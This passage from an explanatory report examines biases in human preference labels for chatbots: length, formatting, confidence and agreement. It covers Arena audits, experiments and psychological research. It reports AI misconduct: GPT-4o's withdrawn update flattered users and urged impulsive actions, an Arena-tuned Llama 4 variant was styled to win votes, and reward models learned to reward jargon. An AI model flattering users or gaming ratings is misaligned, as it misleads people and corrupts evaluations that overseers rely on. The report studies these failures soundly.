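Experts' preferences for verbosity and formality, and their dislike of concise answers, were all about 84% as strong as the crowdworkers', so experts didn't necessarily resist length in particular. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and AI judges may follow simpler rules that these traits capture more easily. Experts may have paid more attention to accuracy, for instance. They may also have chosen less consistently, which would weaken the link between their choices and every trait.

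Replacing crowdworkers with experts would have removed only about a sixth of the length preference in this dataset, and replacing them with GPT-4 Turbo would have removed none.

The preference for verbose answers was about twice as strong in MultiPref as among Arena's volunteers, a gap about three times as large as the one between experts and crowdworkers. This gap can't be attributed to pay, because the answers, instructions and screens also differed. OpenAI's paid labelers only slightly preferred the longer of two short Reddit summaries, so paid raters can show a weaker or stronger length preference than volunteers, depending on what they judge.

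Confident answers won at similar rates in Arena and MultiPref, so this preference also appears among both paid and unpaid raters. Agreeable answers did much better in Arena than in MultiPref, but HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers favoured agreement about as much as Arena's voters did, so paying raters does not reliably prevent that preference.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pay, which would require showing paid and unpaid people the same answers on the same screen and preferably assigning people to the two groups at random.

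### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

If voters reward style, a developer can build a chatbot to suit them. In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick and entered an experimental version on Arena, where it ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

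LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made clear that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the same prompts and compared its answers with those in the released data. Their AI judge rated the Arena version more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. The Arena version also used more bold and italic text, sounded more enthusiastic and engaged more actively with the user, with strengths of 0.94 or more on each trait. It was less formal and somewhat worse at following the requested output format (−0.14).

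The Arena version acknowledged its limits or uncertainty only slightly less than the public model did (−0.03). Its confidence stood out less than its length, formatting and enthusiasm, which were the most obvious results of whatever Meta did to appeal to voters.

The experimental model also fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and sentiment, so its style and sentiment probably contributed to its success. It still ranked ninth in LMArena's worked example, which uses a later set of votes without style control. It is unclear how much of the model's original position came from style, because the two versions may also have differed in how accurate and useful their answers were.

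The model's success with Arena's voters would be stronger evidence of shared tastes if Meta had trained it on labels from its own raters. Meta may instead have used votes or earlier tests from Arena itself, in which case the model's success is little evidence about other groups. LMArena's statement is consistent with both possibilities.

Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires a developer that offers early access to an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version. Developers may still test several anonymous versions privately. A company that always releases the version voters like best will tend to select for longer and more cheerful answers, even without tuning a model for voters, as long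 as the versions differ in those traits.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ratings from its own users. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

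In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The faulty update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

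Unlike an Arena vote, a thumbs-up rates a single answer without requiring the user to compare it with another. Someone with a false belief may therefore never see the answer that would have corrected it. Users also choose when to rate, so the ratings may overrepresent people who feel especially pleased or annoyed. A company could reasonably expect such ratings to differ from the choices of trained annotators, and OpenAI's account suggests that its signals did conflict. But OpenAI doesn't specify in that account whose judgments the primary signal relied on, so the case isn't a direct comparison between users and paid raters.

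OpenAI's tests before release did not expose the update's sycophancy. The company had given the update to a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use were favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the favourable user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

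The model's training helps explain the favourable test result. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test that relies on similar ratings will count the change as an improvement. Testing more users of the same kind would have measured more precisely how much they liked the update, but not whether it was good for them. The expert testers noticed something that the ratings didn't show, although they were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

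The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed in combination. These included changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, which in some cases made sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish a comparison of the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the users' ratings mattered.

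## Experiments that change one trait and hold the rest fixed

The most direct way to measure how a trait affects raters' choices is to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in that trait. In audits of existing labels, the longer of two answers may also come from a better model or contain more facts. Rewriting a single answer to make it longer, more confident or more flattering should remove those other differences. If the rewrite leaves the answer's quality unchanged, any consistent preference for one version is a bias.

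A language model usually does the rewriting, and it rarely changes only the intended trait. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates added length with a plain sentence about the benefits of regular exercise. The longer version mentions "cardiovascular system functionality" and says that people "may experience" the benefits, so it is also more technical and less certain. A rater who rejects it could be objecting to any of these changes. Adding length also always changes something else, because the extra words either add information, which raises the answer's quality, or add nothing, which makes it tedious.

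### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, sound cautious and uncertain, use complex language or use simple language. A fifth version had no style instruction. The models wrote each version from scratch, so the versions could differ in content as well as tone.

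Three separate groups recruited through Prolific judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style requested | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
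|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers flagged errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, but in cautious answers at more than half of it. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either many of them did not, or they mainly checked answers that already sounded doubtful. Complex language had no such effect, which suggests that an assertive tone mattered more than sounding sophisticated.

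The researchers' own figures are rough because each comes from at most 60 answers. Chance could move the 24.6% by about 11 points in either direction, and the true error rates may not differ between styles. But the crowdworkers marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found, if anything, fewer errors in the cautious answers. A higher true error rate in the cautious answers is therefore unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' result.

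Asking for caution also had side effects. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. One model told to be cautious said it knew little about making sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers had the lowest quality scores, and some of those scores were justified. Assertive answers scored only slightly above those written without a style instruction. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in preference labels and found a similar asymmetry, with raters avoiding uncertainty but not rewarding extra certainty.

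Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. An earlier experiment in the same paper supports that possibility. When crowdworkers were shown an answer to a different prompt, they marked it as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression apparently affected their judgments of accuracy.

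The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a confident tone makes raters miss errors, but weaker evidence about how much they prefer that tone. The groups scored answers, whereas a preference dataset would record choices between two versions with identical facts.

### Length against accuracy

In *Style Over Substance* (COLING 2025, first released in 2023), Wu and Aji tested how raters weigh length against accuracy and grammar. GPT-4 answered 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long and were either correct or had one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Wu and Aji edited any answer that lacked the intended flaw. The major errors were obvious, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing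 and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, though the qualification concerns their English rather than the subjects of the questions.

The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess that works like Bradley-Terry scores. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table converts the ratings into how often the first answer should beat the second, counting a tie as half a win.

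| First answer | Second answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| Correct, 100 words | Major factual errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Major factual errors, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% | 21% |
| Major factual errors, 100 words | Bad grammar, 100 words | 51% | 22% | 63% |

Crowdworkers favoured a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one. Doubling the length of a correct answer raised its chances of being preferred more than removing about three major errors from a long answer. Some workers may have clicked at random despite a compulsory 20-second wait, but random clicking would pull every figure towards 50%, so it could not create a preference for length.

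The experts liked length about as much as the crowdworkers did, but they cared far more about accuracy. The experts' figures are less precise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Experts in MultiPref also shared most of the crowdworkers' preference for length.

Wu and Aji also report that raters judged factual errors more kindly than bad grammar. Among crowdworkers, an answer with one minor factual error should beat an ungrammatical one about 58% of the time, but answers with major errors were rated about the same as ungrammatical ones. Experts strongly preferred ungrammatical answers to those with major errors.

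Wu and Aji had crowdworkers rate accuracy separately, but this did little to help them catch errors. Short answers with major errors scored 955 for accuracy and short correct ones scored 963, a gap too small to matter. Raters who cannot or do not check facts will still miss errors when asked about accuracy.

### Adding padding, jargon or flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to changing one trait at a time. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using a method called double rewriting:

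1. GPT-4o writes an answer to a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the trait, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to remove the trait again.
4. Raters compare the two rewrites, and the researchers set the original aside.

GPT-4o rewrote both of the last two versions, so if it tends to smooth the prose or drop details, both should show it. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix these changes with the effect of the trait. Double rewriting can't remove side effects that come with the trait itself. If GPT-4o always makes the text vaguer when adding flattery and more precise when removing it, raters will still see versions that differ in both flattery and precision.

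The researchers collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per trait and took the majority. For four of the traits, the raters were Prolific users in the US and UK who had passed the platform's test for AI tasks. They could choose either answer or a tie and had to explain their choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions in those pairs were about research on language technology.

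People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the more technical one 20.9% of the time. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges picked it in 75–85% of pairs. Reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, disagreeing with the human majority on roughly 41% of them.

For length, the reward models also differed from people in their overall rate, choosing the longer version 60% of the time. They chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People therefore liked structure even when the researchers tried to hold everything else constant.

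Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in each trait correlated with the choice. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On average, then, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had more of a trait, while the reward model was more likely to. People's preferences varied widely by trait, however, since they disliked jargon and liked structure.

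Jargon is the clearest example of an audit and an experiment giving different results. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. When GPT-4o added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose the version with jargon 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, technical words probably accompany knowledgeable answers, and a reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward the words themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues later retrained reward models on rewritten pairs to counter this.

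### How much 100 pairs can establish

For a share p based on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 pairs and a result of 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points. The samples here were slightly smaller because some pairs ended in a tie or a three-way split.

| Version with more of the trait | Pairs with a majority | People chose it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
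| Longer | 89 | 33.7% | 24–44% |
| More technical | 91 | 20.9% | 13–29% |
| More sycophantic | 85 | about 50% | about 39–61% |

The results for length and jargon are clearly below 50%. The interval for sycophancy includes moderate preferences in either direction. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the pairs that differed, which is within that interval. The experiment is therefore consistent with those audits, but it rules out a human preference for sycophancy as strong as the AI judges'.

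Raters also often disagreed about individual pairs. Based on the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, the votes on sycophancy were unanimous in only about 22% of the pairs with a majority. If three raters chose between two answers at random, they would be unanimous 25% of the time. So there is little sign that the raters consistently liked flattery in some answers and disliked it in others.

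Taking the majority of three votes also exaggerates raters' preferences. If each rater independently had a 39% chance of choosing the longer version of any pair, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time. Audits usually count single choices, so the gap between the 34% here and the 54–62% in most length audits is slightly smaller than it looks.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found a clearer preference for sycophancy in three preregistered trials with 2,405 participants in the US. Cheng had also led the *ELEPHANT* study of sympathy and indirectness in preference labels.

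In the first two trials, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute in which the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. The approving replies were GPT-4o's own, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The model then rewrote each one in the same style but with the opposite verdict, following a human commenter's arguments.

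In the third trial, participants talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were for sycophantic replies, with 95% intervals in brackets. Quality and willingness to use the AI again were rated from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7.

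| Rating | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
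| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher, and none of the intervals includes zero. Those who received sycophantic replies also felt more strongly that they were in the right, by one to two points out of seven, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. A preference dataset would record only the higher rating, not these changes in the participants' attitudes.

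Friendliness does not seem to explain the result. The first trial also compared warm, informal replies with machine-like ones, and style had little effect on how people rated the adviser. In the second trial, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but sycophancy swayed their view of the dispute about as much as it swayed those who thought an AI had written the reply.

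The main weakness is that none of the trials had a neutral reply, so participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being praised. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read it as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, and someone who had read both might have noticed what the flattering one left out.

### Why the results differ

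The experiments on length changed different things. Wu and Aji's 100-word answers had room for more content than their 50-word ones, and people preferred them. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for more words, and people mostly rejected the longer answers. People may well like length that adds information and dislike padding, which is also consistent with Hu and colleagues' tests of detailed and repeated answers. That would explain why longer answers win in most audits, where much of the extra text presumably adds information. The bias would still not be harmless, because Wu and Aji's crowdworkers also rewarded extra text that was badly wrong.

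For agreement, one likely difference is whether the rater has a personal stake. Cheng and colleagues' participants read verdicts on their own behaviour, or on behaviour they had been told to imagine as theirs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to somebody else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so a reply calling that person "absolutely right" did little to flatter the rater.

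The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, however. If only a personal stake mattered, real conflicts should have produced larger effects than imagined ones, but Cheng and colleagues' third trial, which used real conflicts, had the smallest estimates. This does not refute the explanation, because the trials differed in other ways and their intervals overlap. The two teams also made different changes to the replies. Cheng and colleagues reversed the verdict, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to validate the user's view without being "over the top". A direct test would have users and strangers choose between the same two replies to the users' own messages.

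Two later experiments suggest that people react more strongly when a chatbot is less agreeable than usual than when it is more agreeable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, or one of two sycophantic versions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference.

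The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. On a test where users stated their views, it agreed with them 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version. The objective version was less popular, but it was more accurate when users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions (82%, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot).

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy can even make people like a chatbot less. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants rated a chatbot with extra sycophancy as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. The ordinary version already gave 63% more arguments for what the participant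 was inclined to do than against it. Chatbot Arena's votes fit the same pattern, because voters rejected unwarranted criticism much more often than unwarranted agreement.

But people do sometimes choose flattery over a neutral alternative. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so a question about usefulness might have favored a different chatbot.

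Most of these experiments also used similar raters. Hosking, Bharadwaj, Cheng, and Naveed and Fain all recruited through Prolific, as PRISM did. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers came from the same platform as most of HH-RLHF's. So although the experiments isolate traits better than the audits do, they add few new groups of raters.

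## Psychological explanations of the rater biases

Several findings from psychological research that predates chatbot rating, on how people judge unfamiliar claims, advice and praise, resemble the rater biases. If the biases come from habits that most people share, raters from a new vendor will have them too. But a developer might reduce the biases by giving the same raters more time and a way to check answers, if the cause is rushed work with no means of checking.

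### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. It depends on factors such as font, handwriting, a speaker's accent and the contrast between text and background (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). People tend to believe statements that are easier to read, even though none of these factors affects whether a statement is true.

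Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in fainter colours such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

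In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that visual clarity had a small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. But estimates for visual clarity vary widely, and one experiment found effects above 1.

In a 2009 review, Alter and Oppenheimer argued that fluency influences judgment in the same way whatever produces it. Silva and colleagues found a limit to this by training people to distrust fluency. Participants answered easy true-or-false questions with immediate feedback. The false statements always appeared in clear colours for some participants, and were always ones they had seen before for others. The training reversed the usual effect of fluency more easily for colour than for repetition. In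 a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust clear colours did not also distrust repeated statements. Feedback can therefore change how people interpret fluency, but the lesson may not carry over from one source to another.

Difficult wording can also count against a writer. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took excerpts from six graduate-school application essays and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Each of 71 Stanford students read one excerpt and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67, versions with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and fully rewritten versions averaged −2.1.

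Swapping words mechanically might have lowered the application essays' ratings by spoiling the prose. Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse with a sociology abstract, replacing its long words with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. The statistical evidence from the essays is weaker than reported. The test comparing their three versions gives a p-value of about 0.09, whereas the paper reports one below 0.05, although a test for a steady decline in ratings as words get longer does pass that threshold.

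Fluency fits the experiment in which people mostly rejected answers with added jargon and chose those with a clearer structure. It is a poor explanation for the preference for length, because longer answers take more effort to read. It might contribute to the preference for agreement, since an answer that repeats the user's view will feel familiar, but this is speculative.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

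People often assume that a confident speaker knows more, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two-thirds said they would rather hire that one, according to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed to students and, in the third experiment, how often students thought the advisers had been right.

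Confidence can backfire when people learn that the speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, unless the witness had made an error, when they found the confident one less credible. The same reversal occurred when 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and then learned that both had been wrong about something else that day (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*).

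This correction can help with chatbot answers only if raters find out about the errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much finding out matters. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess. The researchers decided in advance which advisers would be right and which would sound confident. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30%.

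In their second study, 377 people either learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, never learned, or could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table shows how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it fully.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
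| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

With free feedback, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated inaccurate advisers as less credible when the advisers had been confident (2.39 out of 5) than when they had been unsure (2.98). Without feedback, confidence raised advisers' credibility and influence, and accuracy affected neither.

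When feedback cost a ticket, an adviser's confidence also discouraged people from checking. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Those who never bought any moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unconfident ones. Buyers moved about equally far towards both, though people who chose to buy feedback may have been more careful to begin with.

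Most raters are closer to the groups without free feedback, because they aren't told whether the answer they chose was correct. Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown also hide the models' names during a vote, so voters cannot take a model's past mistakes into account. Raters can look facts up, but that takes time, and they may feel less need to check a confident answer. This could explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked so few errors in assertive answers, even though they were instructed to check facts.

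The confidence heuristic does not mean that people dislike every expression of doubt. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (11 studies, 4,806 participants), Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a judgment that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

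This distinction may help explain the penalty for hedging in preference data. Several features that lost votes combined uncertainty with a failure to answer, which is closer to "I'm not sure" than to "a 70% chance of rain". If Gaertig and Simmons's results carry over to chatbots, an answer could state its uncertainty precisely without losing votes.

Whether more careful thinking weakens the confidence heuristic is less clear. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see very confident forecasters as less expert than moderately confident ones, unless the situation seemed predictable. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking, by contrast, prefer the overconfident adviser more. Both results can be true, because enjoying thinking and resisting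 a tempting first answer are different traits, but a developer could not assume that keen, thoughtful raters would be immune to the heuristic.

### The number of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiments on persuasion offer an explanation for the bias toward length. The researchers gave students either a few or many arguments for introducing a compulsory exam, and varied the quality of the arguments and whether the exam was likely to affect the students. Students who were unlikely to be affected found a longer list of arguments more persuasive, even if the arguments were weak. Those who were likely to be affected judged the arguments by their quality, and adding weak ones did not persuade them.

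On this account, people who aren't motivated or able to assess each point in an answer judge it by how many points it makes. This fits Wu and Aji's finding that crowdworkers preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one. It may also explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters rejected padded answers. Padding adds words without adding points, and having to explain each choice may have made those raters think harder.

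The comparison is imperfect because Petty and Cacioppo measured whether students agreed with a proposal, not which of two texts they preferred. A rater may find a long answer more useful without being persuaded of anything.

### Agreement and flattery

In experiments that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne found that people liked strangers more when the strangers' opinions matched their own. Liking a person is different from judging an answer, but Deans-Browne and Singmann reported in *Cognition* in 2026 that people's prior beliefs had more influence than argument quality on how good they thought everyday arguments were. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, extended this work to other kinds of flawed argument.

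Flattery can please people even when it comes from a machine and they know it is empty. In a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, people played a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Some believed the praise reflected their performance, while others knew it did not. Both groups felt better about themselves and the computer than people who received plain feedback. In recent chatbot experiments, however, people often liked an ordinary, already agreeable chatbot at least as much as one with extra flattery, which suggests the effect has a limit.

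Raters might also favour agreement without enjoying it, because their own opinion is often the only evidence they have. Suppose a rater is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and sees two answers, one that agrees with them and one that disagrees. If the two models are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently of the rater, the agreeing answer is right whenever the rater is, or 70% of the time. A rater who cannot check the answers therefore does best by choosing the one that agrees, even though this rewards a wrong answer in the other 30% of cases.

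These two reasons for favouring agreement have different remedies. People who treat their own opinion as evidence should choose differently once they see proof that they were wrong, but those who enjoy approval may still prefer it, particularly when the subject is their own behaviour and no fact could settle the matter.

### Preferences made up on the spot

A rival explanation attributes the biases more to the task than to the rater. A rater with little time, vague criteria and no way to check facts may have no real preference between two answers but must still choose one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels arise in this way. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never considered, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. Raters may also interpret the criteria differently,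 for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the consistency of ratings in PRISM and found 683 cases in which the same participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also say that the median participant was inconsistent more than half the time. This fits the overall 20% only if participants with many such cases were much more consistent, or if the median leaves out some of the consistent participants.

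They then classified 44 inconsistencies involving identical exchanges. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, and most of the rest confusion about the task. Because they selected these cases for their large differences, the classification does not show how often people contradict themselves. PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, so some may have scored the same greeting lower because it appeared next to a better answer.

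Their other dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is. Annotators who rated less consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistency does not always average out. However, the scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

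Neither test looked at length, tone or agreement. Random choices would not favour any of these, so raters without a real preference could produce a bias only by relying on the same visible cue. Suppose that 80% of choices reflect real judgments that favour long and short answers equally, and that raters make the other 20% on the spot, picking the longer answer four times out of five. The longer answer would then win 56% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%), as it did in WebGPT. A modest share of choices without a real preference could therefore produce a typical length bias, but only if habits such as those above lead raters to favour longer answers.

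Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect real preferences. They propose repeating, rewording and reordering some items to find out which labels to trust. It is not yet known whether filtering labels this way would improve a reward model. Their experiments did not vary time pressure or access to facts.

### Strain from the work

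Stressful working conditions might also give raters a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material for long periods come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Workers who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting content might all develop this preference, so hiring more of them would not cancel it out.

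If raters make a share f of their labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of labels are made under strain and δ is 15 percentage points, the comforting answer would win 53% of the time instead of 50%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gives it a score lead of about 0.12 points.

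Similarity between raters makes this average shift harder to measure but does not change it. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent raters.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no rater data, and their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. They make five predictions, including that a rater's preference for validation will grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing that prediction would require company records of what each rater saw and when.

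Even if the hypothesis is correct, it would explain only a small part of the pattern across datasets. It concerns emotional validation, mostly in conversations about distress, and does not imply that strained raters will favour longer technical answers. It also applies mainly to paid workers. Stack Exchange users and Arena voters do not label disturbing material for a living, but they also favour longer answers, and Arena voters favour agreement about as much as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers do. Both groups share other conditions with paid raters, such as limited time and no feedback.

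### What time, expertise and feedback should change

The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the biases. Some predictions in the table are inferences from the experiments above rather than results with chatbot raters.

| Explanation | More time | More expertise | Learning which answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text seems truer | Little change unless raters notice why the text is easy | Weaker on familiar subjects | Weaker, and possibly reversed |
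| Confidence suggests knowledge | Weaker if raters use the time to check | Weaker where raters can spot errors | Weaker, with confident errors penalised most |
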